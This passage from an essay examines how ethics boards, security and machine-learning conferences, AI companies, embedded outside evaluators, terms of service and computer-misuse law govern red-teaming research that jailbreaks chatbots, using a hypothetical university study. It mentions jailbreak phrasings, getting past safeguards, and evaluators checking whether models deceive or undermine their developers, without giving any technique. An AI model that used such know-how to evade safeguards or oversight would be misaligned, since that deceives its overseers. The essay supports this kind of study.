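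In April 2021 the same group sent the kernel project patches for an unrelated study, and the dispute became much more public. The project banned the university from contributing. University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021) announced that the computer science department had suspended the research and would investigate how it had been approved. Kernel developers began reversing and re-examining 190 earlier patches from the group, which the researchers said they had submitted in response to real bugs. According to a reader's comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board thanked 85 developers for this work. None of the three flawed patches had entered the kernel, but the study took up a great deal of other people's time.

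The whole program committee then examined the paper and the documents that the authors had given their board, and found that the board had received too little detail about the experiment. Committee members still disagreed about whether this was human-subjects research, but they had no doubt that the researchers had violated the autonomy of people affected by the study, contrary to the Menlo Report. The committee concluded that an experiment on a simulated open-source project would have produced equal or better evidence with much less potential for harm. The authors withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on a retraction.

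The board's answer makes some sense if the study was about a process for checking code. But that process consists largely of people deciding whether to accept a patch, and the researchers deceived those people to observe their decisions. One LWN reader thought the outrage was excessive and compared the experiment to the fake phishing emails that employers send to staff. Another replied that a senior person authorises such tests and that employees have usually accepted terms that allow them. The maintainers had not agreed to any such terms.

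IEEE S&P said it had been a mistake to request a board's determination after the experiment, because researchers should obtain one before they begin. By the time this board answered, it could no longer protect the maintainers. Even an early, fully informed finding of "no human subjects" would have meant only that the Common Rule did not apply, not that the study was ethical. A single case cannot show how often boards misjudge security research, particularly when the board had an incomplete description, but it does show why researchers should not treat a determination as a judgment of the whole study's ethics.

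A red team could make a similar mistake by describing a study of people as a test of a company's safeguards. Suppose the hypothetical team also records how long each company takes to notice its requests and close its accounts. If employees make those decisions, the team is observing people who do not know they are part of an experiment, and it should tell the board.

### Other countries, missing boards and missing expertise

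Outside the United States, researchers may have no ethics board to consult. Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that other countries may leave review to researchers' discretion or require it only for certain types of funding. The Common Rule also covers research abroad that the US government supports, though the supporting agency may accept local procedures instead if they protect subjects at least as well.

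Differences between boards can also tempt researchers to look for a lenient one. *Beyond Research Ethics* warns of "jurisdiction hopping", in which researchers move a study to avoid particular rules. This would be easy in red-teaming, because people can use the same chatbots from many countries. A team with partners at several universities could hire its annotators through the partner with the most permissive board. The team should not do this if it would be embarrassed to explain the choice in its paper.

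Independent researchers and small organisations often have no ethics board. They could work with a university researcher whose board is willing to review the study, or ask people outside the project to criticise the plan in writing before the study begins. Outside critics cannot stop a study as a board can, so researchers should not describe this advice as ethics approval.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ethics boards may decline to review research on security flaws, or lack the knowledge to do so. The Common Rule requires a board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution, but it does not specifically require anyone who understands computer security. Section 46.107 allows a board to fill this gap by inviting specialists, who can advise but not vote.

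### Proposed remedies

Stanford University has tried a separate review for harms to society, the Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020 and relies on control over grant money. Researchers who apply for a grant from the university's AI institute must also submit a short statement. The statement describes the project's main risks to society and to groups within it, sets out principles for reducing them, and explains how the research design follows those principles. The institute first judges the proposals on their merits, and then a panel from fields such as computer science, philosophy, medicine and sociology reviews the ones the institute wants to fund.

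The panel can raise further risks, suggest collaborators and ask for changes. It then makes a recommendation, and the institute releases the money once the researchers have completed the process. The institute makes the final decision, even in the rare cases where the panel recommends against funding.

Bernstein and colleagues reported on the panel's first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals. The panel exchanged comments at least once with the researchers behind all of the large proposals and 29% of the smaller ones. Among the issues it raised most often was dual use, which means that a finding or tool can be used both to protect and to harm. In a survey of participating researchers, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

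These results are encouraging, but they reflect researchers' opinions of the process and do not show whether the projects caused less harm. Researchers may also be inclined to praise a review they must pass to get future grants, although the interviewers were from outside the panel and the funding programme. Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF’s Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) indicates that the institute still required the review for its grants four years later.

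The review would cover a red-teaming study if the team needed one of these grants, but a team that could pay for 12,000 chatbot responses from an existing budget might never go through it. The Stanford Daily reports that the panel has also received requests to review projects outside the grant process, though those requests are voluntary.

Another remedy is to help existing boards understand security research. Sri Ramulu and colleagues describe guidelines by Reidsma and others for boards that review work on software vulnerabilities. The guidelines cover whether to do the research, what unintended harm it might cause and whether attackers could exploit a flaw once it is public. A board could ask nearly the same questions about a jailbreak. But the guidelines cannot help if a board declines to review a study because it has no human subjects.

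Some researchers object that more review would delay useful work. Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite studies that describe board review as sometimes slow and expensive enough to impede research, though they caution that this may not be true of all boards. Delay is a particular problem in red-teaming because a three-month wait leaves users exposed to a flaw for longer, and the developer may have replaced the model before the team can test it. Extra review may also achieve little. In the Stanford survey, 42% of researchers did not say that the process had influenced their design.

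This is a good argument against sending every study to a full committee, but a much weaker one against a short check before the study begins, especially if the team prepares its application while still writing the requests. The amount of review should depend on how dangerous the material is and who has to read it. A study of mildly rude outputs needs less scrutiny than one that seeks weapons instructions, even if neither has human subjects.

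### The application for the hypothetical study

The team should ask its board for a determination before it hires annotators or sends any requests. It should describe everyone it will have contact with, including company employees who may respond to its requests, and explain what information it will collect from each person and what that information is about. If it plans to release individual ratings or study disagreements among annotators later, it should say so now, because those plans could change the board's answer.

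The board also needs to know what the work will be like. The application should say that six people will each read about 2,400 outputs, many of which may contain hate speech or encourage self-harm, not just that "annotators will evaluate chatbot responses." It should name the categories of harmful content and describe the worst material plainly, without including instructions that someone could use to cause harm. The team should attach the text annotators will read before agreeing to take part, and explain how they can stop, what they will be paid and how the team will protect their identities.

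The team should attach its stakeholder analysis and state openly that the published phrasings could be misused, even though the board may be unable to weigh that risk. The team can suggest a specialist for the board to invite. If the board declines to consider the risk, the team should ask someone else with relevant expertise, such as a security researcher from another department, to review that part of the plan before the study starts.

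Models change quickly, so the application should describe the kinds of chatbots and requests the team intends to test, without depending on particular versions. Once a board has approved a study, the team must report proposed changes and normally wait for approval before making them. The Common Rule allows a single experienced board member to approve minor changes, which could include replacing one chatbot with its successor. Adding a category of harmful material for the annotators to read would probably not be minor.

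In its paper, the team should report exactly what the board decided. Determining that a study did not involve human subjects is very different from approving it. In either case, the team still needs to explain why the study was worth its risks.

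## How conferences and AI companies review this work

A university board's decision may be the only outside check on a red-teaming study before it starts. If the team submits a paper to a conference, reviewers judge the finished study. AI companies also do their own red-teaming and mostly decide how to review it. Conferences and companies can both consider the misuse that US boards leave out, but conferences do so after the study is done, and companies have a financial interest in what they decide.

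### Six security conferences

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito compare the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences. In the table below, "sometimes" means that a conference encourages the item or requires it only in certain cases.

| What authors must provide | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | IEEE EuroS&P | ACM CCS | NDSS | ACM AsiaCCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
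| Stakeholder analysis | Yes | No | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Weighing of benefits and harms | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Mitigations | Yes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Discussion of dual use or misuse | Sometimes | No | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Report of ethics-board review | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Coordinated disclosure of flaws | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
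| Conference may reject for poor ethics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hypothetical team would therefore face very different requirements at different conferences. USENIX would expect a full stakeholder analysis, while EuroS&P would expect the team to weigh benefits against harms but would not ask for a separate section. AsiaCCS requires none of the seven items but can still reject the paper on ethical grounds. Because EuroS&P and AsiaCCS each give authors only a sentence or two of guidance, the team's paper could be rejected under a standard it could not have read beforehand.

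None of the six conferences requires every paper to discuss misuse. This gap is surprising for jailbreak papers, since the greatest danger usually comes from people who copy the method. A good analysis of harms would cover misuse anyway, but at four of the conferences an author who omits it breaks no specific rule. The team can avoid the problem by following the rules of the strictest conference it might submit to. This takes little effort if the team starts before the study, but it may be impossible afterwards, because annotators can't be warned about work they have already done.

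Happe and Cito doubt that the 2026 rules will reduce harm much, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing a danger without doing anything about it. They want conferences to ask which concrete steps prevent misuse, under what conditions authors release their code, and how defenders can protect themselves. This would be an improvement, but strictly requiring mitigations would disadvantage studies that find a weakness nobody yet knows how to fix. Conferences could avoid this by letting authors list the remaining harms, as USENIX does.

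USENIX tells authors that an ethics board's approval does not replace their own analysis, because USENIX does not expect boards to know computer security well. Authors who study people but have no board to consult must say so. When registering a paper, authors must attest that they considered the ethics of the research, believe they did it ethically, and have ethical plans for what happens after publication.

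USENIX also requires papers on the security of machine learning, including jailbreaks, to describe the assumed attacker, the part of the system under attack, and how general and practical the attack is. This rule is meant to improve the science, but it also helps with the ethics. The hypothetical team would have to say whether its attacker is a curious teenager with a free account or a skilled criminal with money to spend. Reviewers could then judge whether that person would learn anything new from the paper.

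### What reviewers can do about a finished study

USENIX set a submission deadline of 5 February for the second round of its 2026 conference and promised decisions by 14 May. A team submitting then would already have sent its requests and paid its annotators. USENIX had stopped offering major revisions, so reviewers could only accept a paper, accept it subject to small changes that the authors had about two weeks to make, or reject it. They could ask for a clearer account of the study's limitations but could not require the team to run a smaller or safer experiment.

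The main sanction is therefore rejection, which matters a great deal to a doctoral student but may do nothing for the people at risk. USENIX allows authors to post a paper online while it is under review, so a dangerous phrasing may be public before anyone objects. Researchers can also submit a rejected paper to another conference. Reviewers must keep submissions confidential, which protects honest authors from having their ideas stolen, but reviewers at the next conference may therefore never learn why the paper was rejected.

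Conference review still affects what researchers do before they submit, because they already know the rules. USENIX may reject a paper if the researchers found a vulnerability and did not tell the responsible company before submitting, unless they give a convincing ethical reason for waiting. A team that wants to publish there has to contact the four developers months before a reviewer checks whether it did. This works only if the rule is specific enough to follow and reviewers enforce it. In the Linux kernel case, one of four reviewers briefly mentioned an ethical concern and nobody pursued it.

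### Machine-learning conferences

Many jailbreak papers go to machine-learning conferences instead, which have relied more on authors to declare problems. NeurIPS asked for a statement of broader impact in 2020 and replaced it the following year with a checklist. Besides the question about board approval, the checklist now includes questions about harmful uses of the work and about safeguards for releasing data or models that people could easily misuse. Authors can answer "no" if they explain why. A technical reviewer who notices a problem can refer the paper to ethics reviewers, who advise the people deciding whether to accept it.

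ICML has required an impact statement since 2024 but has let authors use a stock sentence if they see no consequences that need special discussion. ICLR requires authors to follow its code of ethics and encourages, but does not require, an ethics statement. The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which cover language technology, use a more detailed checklist. It covers what instructions annotators received, including any warnings about risks, how the researchers recruited and paid them, and whether an ethics board approved the data collection.

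None of these general forms was designed for a study that deliberately produces thousands of harmful outputs. The hypothetical team could truthfully answer ACL's questions about its annotators and still say little about the people a published jailbreak might hurt. At ICML, the team could in principle paste in the stock sentence. That would be indefensible for this study, though a busy reviewer who cared mainly about success rates might accept it.

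A checklist takes little time and reaches thousands of authors, most of whom are doing nothing dangerous. A full stakeholder analysis of a slightly faster training algorithm would waste everyone's time. But a checklist depends on authors recognising when their own work is dangerous. Happe and Cito cite an earlier audit of NeurIPS impact statements as evidence that requiring researchers to discuss harm does not by itself lead them to deal with it.

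### How companies choose testers and topics

When a company red-teams its own model, it chooses the testers, the topics and the rules. In 2023, OpenAI invited experts in fields ranging from chemistry to child safety to apply to its Red Teaming Network. It wanted people from different countries and backgrounds with no conflicts of interest, and it offered to pay them. It also warned that projects often involved non-disclosure agreements or stayed confidential indefinitely. A tester who found something alarming might therefore be unable to tell anyone outside the company.

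In a 2025 account of its work on 100 generative AI products, Microsoft's red team argued for using specialists because a language model can often recognise hate speech but is less reliable at judging answers about medicine or chemical weapons. Google's 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 describes outside groups chosen for their expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and biological risks. The hypothetical team lacked this advantage because it had no chemist to assess answers about chemical weapons.

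Companies treat the most dangerous topics differently from ordinary harmful content. Anthropic reported in 2023 that it had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts testing what its model could reveal, and it published general conclusions without the details. For nuclear weapons, it worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret and a private company cannot easily judge the model's answers alone. A university team rarely has such a partner, which is another reason to leave these topics out.

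Outsiders can see much less of how a company decides whether to approve a proposed test than of how a conference reviews a paper. Staff may carefully debate whether to generate a certain kind of material, or a manager may approve it in an afternoon. Conference reviewers would at least expect the researchers to explain their decision in writing. A company that does not publish its study does not have to explain its decision to outsiders unless a law or contract requires it.

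### Which rules bind a private company

The Common Rule does not apply to a private company's research on people when no federal agency conducts, funds or regulates it. The company could hire six contractors to read 12,000 harmful outputs, or test how its users respond to persuasive falsehoods, without consulting an ethics board. Some companies consult one voluntarily, and a university researcher working with a company may still need the university's approval.

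An AI company's contractors have whatever protection employment and workplace-safety law gives them, and data-protection law limits what the company may do with its customers' conversations. Criminal law may forbid producing some material even for a test. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. A company can comply with all of these laws without an independent review of whether a particular test was ethical.

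Anthropic and OpenAI have also voluntarily pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Such a pledge can create public pressure, but what the evaluators may see and publish depends on their contracts.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside evaluators would work inside their organisations. Most of these evaluators study whether a model might deceive or undermine its developer, rather than whether a chatbot will write hate speech. Their agreements still show, in unusual detail, how much control a company keeps over outside scrutiny.

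Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such arrangements. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, so they have missed risks that arose during training or internal use, and they cannot see how the company's monitoring works. This argument is weaker for harmful content from a deployed chatbot, since a researcher can learn what the public receives by using the public service. Inside access could still help explain why a safeguard fails.

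Before these announcements, companies had strong control over what evaluators published. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company approved which of its non-public facts could appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and a company could leave the exercise without a public announcement. METR acknowledged that it depended on good relations with the companies. It also wrote that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

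Anthropic had even more power over a later review of one of its own risk reports. The company could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. But if a company does veto a review, the public may never learn that the review existed.

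Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic gave up its veto over the team's reports but kept the right to require narrow redactions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets.

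Redactions can matter a great deal even when a company has no veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, though METR could share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

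When the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the missing material either. White acknowledged that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This is a valuable protection because it lets readers know where they are relying on METR's judgment, although they still cannot check that judgment.

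OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The four assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Terms vary among the four. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs.

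Transluce controls the content of its report, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce can tell the public which access requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions seriously affected its conclusions.

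These terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but agreed that the programme did not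 meet Altman's commitment.

A dispute about the scope of the work soon followed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described six people working at OpenAI for four months, studying models during training, testing and internal use. In early December, Apollo's head of research complained publicly that OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but they know about the disagreement because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. Any researcher who signs an agreement with a company should ask for the same right.

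If an evaluator finds a phrasing that makes a chatbot give weapons instructions, redacting it from the report protects the public. Redacting a fact because a competitor could use it mainly protects the company, though a company that fears a dangerous race may think this also benefits the public. A contract that covers all "non-public information" doesn't distinguish between these cases. It would be better if the company had to give a reason for each redaction and an independent person could check it.

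The hypothetical team has no inside access, but it doesn't need any company's approval for its report unless it agrees to that in a contract or the service's terms. Another group with accounts on the same chatbots can repeat its test. Outside red-teaming of deployed models is therefore still necessary, however much access embedded evaluators get.

### Boards, conferences and companies compared

The comparison below uses US university boards, the security and machine-learning conferences described above, and a company reviewing red-teaming that it runs or commissions.

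| | University board | Conference | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does review happen? | Before the study starts | After the study, when the authors submit a paper | Whenever the company chooses, often before a model's release |
| Whom does it protect? | Research subjects | Potentially anyone the study or paper affects | Users and the public, alongside the company's own interests |
| Does it weigh misuse? | Rarely; the rules exclude long-range effects of the findings | Often, but few rules require it | Yes; preventing misuse is a common reason for testing |
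| What can it enforce? | It can stop research that needs its approval | It can reject the paper | It can cancel a test, hold back a model and enforce its contracts with testers |
| What becomes public? | Usually only what the researchers report | The accepted paper and any ethics statement in it | What the company releases, plus evaluators' reports after redaction |

A university board is best placed to protect the annotators, because it can require changes before they read anything. It can also stop a study without having to consider whether the results would have been interesting. Its main weakness is its narrow remit, which often excludes the whole study and almost always excludes the likely victims of misuse.

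Conference reviewers are more likely than a board to understand the attack. They also have its success rates, so they don't have to guess, as a board reading a proposal does, whether any phrasing will work on all four chatbots. But they cannot undo the annotators' distress or make people forget a method that is already online. Conferences could reduce this problem by advising on risky studies before they begin, though volunteer reviewers already have a lot to read.

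Of the three, only a company can repair the model, and it may know things about the safeguards that no board or reviewer could find out. It can also test a dangerous capability before the public has access to it. These are strong reasons for companies to do this work, but a company's review is not enough on its own, because the company decides which tests to run and which results to publish, and it would lose money if the results were bad.

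## Testing against a developer's terms of service

A team without a contract for inside access must still accept a company's terms of service to test its commercial chatbot. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. It concluded that these terms would prohibit independent research on getting past chatbots' guardrails, despite the importance of that research. Four of the five companies have since issued new terms, which still forbid such testing without the company's consent.

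### What the policies forbid

The table below draws on OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which the tracking site ConductAtlas dates to 12 November in its *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It also covers Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) for the United States and the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct*, last revised in April 2025, applies to organisations that buy its AI services.

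| Developer | What it forbids | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards | Case-by-case exceptions for approved partners |
| Anthropic | Deliberately bypassing guardrails, including by instructing a model to produce harmful outputs | Prior authorisation |
| Google | Jailbreaking and adversarial prompting | Google's own safety and bug testing programs |
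| SpaceXSI | Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and circumventing safeguards | Membership of an official red team, or written consent |
| Microsoft | Generating harmful content | Tests of Microsoft's generative AI that follow its penetration-testing rules |

OpenAI's ban on unsolicited testing describes the hypothetical study almost exactly, since nobody at the company has asked for it. Later in the same document, OpenAI allows customers to use its models for research, model evaluation and benchmarking. That permission belongs to a set of rules about training other models and does not exempt research from the ban.

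Anthropic's rule could cover the team's plain requests as well as its four attack phrasings, because a plain request also instructs the model to produce something harmful. Anthropic separately bans "sustained and needless" abuse of its models. A team with a good reason for each request could argue that its abuse was not needless.

Google's terms leave more room for argument. Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Google may make exceptions for scientific or educational reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Google's announcement, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, mentioned academic uses. The terms of a particular service also take precedence over Google's general terms when the two conflict, so a researcher might hope that the exception would override the ban on jailbreaking. But Google has only reserved the right to make exceptions,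 and a team that has not asked for one should not assume that it has one.

Microsoft comes closest to giving standing permission, but it lets customers use the harmful results only for their own internal evaluation and reporting. A paper that quoted an output would probably break that condition, and researchers would need to ask whether they could publish even a success rate.

The team's script may also break OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which forbid users to extract outputs automatically. These terms cover individual accounts outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Researchers automating requests normally use the API, which is covered by a business contract, OpenAI's *Services Agreement*. That contract also requires customers to follow OpenAI's policies, so changing the type of account doesn't solve the main problem.

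### Losing an account or breaking a contract

The most likely consequence of breaking the terms is that the company closes the team's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied other people's work, and gave no warning or explanation. Lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult if the company has blocked the researcher's credit card and email address.

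Suspension can also disrupt work that has nothing to do with red-teaming. Google reserves the right to delete a person's whole Google Account for a serious or repeated breach, so a red-teamer who used a personal account could lose years of email. The team should use separate accounts in the university's name. Google and OpenAI both allow appeals, but an appeal will not help much if the team did what the company accused it of.

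A breach of the terms is also a breach of contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for example, state that they are a contract and incorporate the usage policy. A company could sue for damages, but these normally compensate for an actual loss, and the team would have paid for its 3,000 requests. The company could also ask a court to order the team to stop. OpenAI sends most disputes with individual users to arbitration but makes an exception for such orders.

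The university may have more to lose than the researchers do. Google and OpenAI require organisations to cover certain costs if an outsider sues over the organisation's breach of the terms. Google also requires an authorised representative to accept the terms for an organisation, and a doctoral student usually has no such authority. The university's legal office should therefore see the terms before anybody accepts them.

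### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an incident can count towards that sum.

The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database for money. His department's rules forbade this, but he was entitled to use the database for his work. The Court held that people exceed authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Using a part that is open to them for an improper reason does not count.

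The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's ban on unauthorized access is hard to apply to red-teaming a chatbot. An account holder is allowed to send it messages, and a harmful answer is newly generated text rather than a stored file the user was barred from opening. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington, D.C., sided with researchers who wanted to create false profiles on job sites to test them for discrimination. The court decided that breaking a website's terms for this purpose would not be a crime under the Act.

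However, the Supreme Court did not decide whether a contract can put information off limits or only a technical barrier can. A developer could also argue that a chatbot's safeguards are a technical barrier and that a jailbreak breaks through it. This argument would be much stronger if the team made the chatbot reveal another customer's conversation. Longpre and colleagues report that when OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit by the *New York Times*, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

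A team's legal risk can grow during a study. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms did not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that Power Ventures had violated it by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. If a developer sends the team a similar letter, the team should stop testing and call a lawyer.

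In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Longpre and colleagues quote its definition, which covers testing a "security flaw or vulnerability" if the testing is designed to avoid harm and the findings are used mainly to promote security or safety. It is unclear whether a chatbot's willingness to write hate speech is a security flaw. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting software flaws, as saying the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing.

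British law may be stricter. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised, and a person needs consent for the particular kind of access. In *DPP v. Lennon* (2006), which concerned another offence under the Act, a teenager sent about five million emails to a former employer. The court held that the owner of an email server consents to ordinary messages but not to a flood intended to disrupt it. A prosecutor might similarly argue that a developer consents to ordinary requests but not to jailbreaks that its terms forbid. It is uncertain whether a court would agree, since a jailbreak need not disrupt anything.

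Parliament did not include a defence for public-interest research in the Computer Misuse Act 1990. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one for security researchers. A British team should check whether the law has changed and whether any new defence covers generating harmful text as well as finding conventional security flaws.

### Copyright law

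Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years on the advice of the Copyright Office. One exemption already covers security research on software, and AI researchers asked for another that would let them test generative AI for bias and other harmful outputs.

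In October 2024, the Copyright Office recommended against exempting red-teaming from section 1201, and the Librarian of Congress followed its advice. The Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. Red-teamers did not get explicit protection, but they can take some comfort from this reasoning because it suggests that section 1201 was not their main obstacle. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

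### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues argued in March 2024 that developers should promise not to punish good-faith research. They adapted an earlier proposal for researchers who study social media, and their paper started the current debate about a safe harbor for AI red-teaming.

Longpre and colleagues assessed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They found evidence of a process for appealing against enforcement only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Some companies already had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as gaining access to someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, though Longpre and colleagues thought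 its scope was still ambiguous.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed two commitments by AI companies. Under a legal safe harbor, the company would not sue a researcher who followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, waive the conflicting parts of its terms and make no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake. The researchers would have to avoid harming users, respect their privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

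A company needs some way to recognise researchers before it can leave their accounts open. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted organisations could approve researchers and give them traceable access to the programming interface. Each organisation would answer for any misuse. A company unwilling to share this control could at least offer an appeals process with published criteria and decisions.

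Longpre and colleagues based their proposal partly on informal discussions among themselves and others they worked with, who had reported that researchers were choosing safer topics or delaying publication. They acknowledge that this sample left out people whom the terms had deterred completely. It therefore cannot show how much research the terms prevent. Three of the proposal's authors, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, then took the idea to US policymakers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), they pointed out that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research.

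### Which protections exist in 2026

HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January. Companies that adopt it authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems, promise not to take legal action and agree to support the researcher if somebody else sues. Adoption is voluntary, so a team has to check whether each developer has adopted it and for which systems.

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept tighter control of their own programs. In its disclosure policy, for example, Anthropic expects researchers to do no more than is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. That rule makes sense for someone who finds a way into a database, but it poorly suits the hypothetical team, which wants to measure a success rate. A reporting program's safe harbor generally protects only the kinds of testing the program accepts.

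Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) observed that the EU's AI Act required testing but did not specify minimum conditions for outside researchers' access. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, partly filled this gap. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety and security chapter promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after a model's release. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find.

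The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse other people's data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The chapter comes close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted because it addresses both lawsuits and closed accounts, but evaluators have to apply to the company, which chooses among them using its own published criteria. The chapter also concentrates on large-scale risks, such as help with chemical weapons or serious cyberattacks. A team that tested a chatbot for hate speech without applying could not count on its protection.

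Davidson and colleagues want companies to add a standard "Research Use" addendum to their terms, which would permit genuine research under appropriate ethical oversight. This would be simpler for researchers than negotiating with each company. The companies and universities would still have to agree on what counts as appropriate oversight, which is difficult when many ethics boards decline to review red-teaming.

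### Whether breaking the terms can be ethical

A team might be wrong to break its agreement even if it is safe from a lawsuit. The Menlo Report recognises that the duty to respect such agreements can conflict with the public interest.

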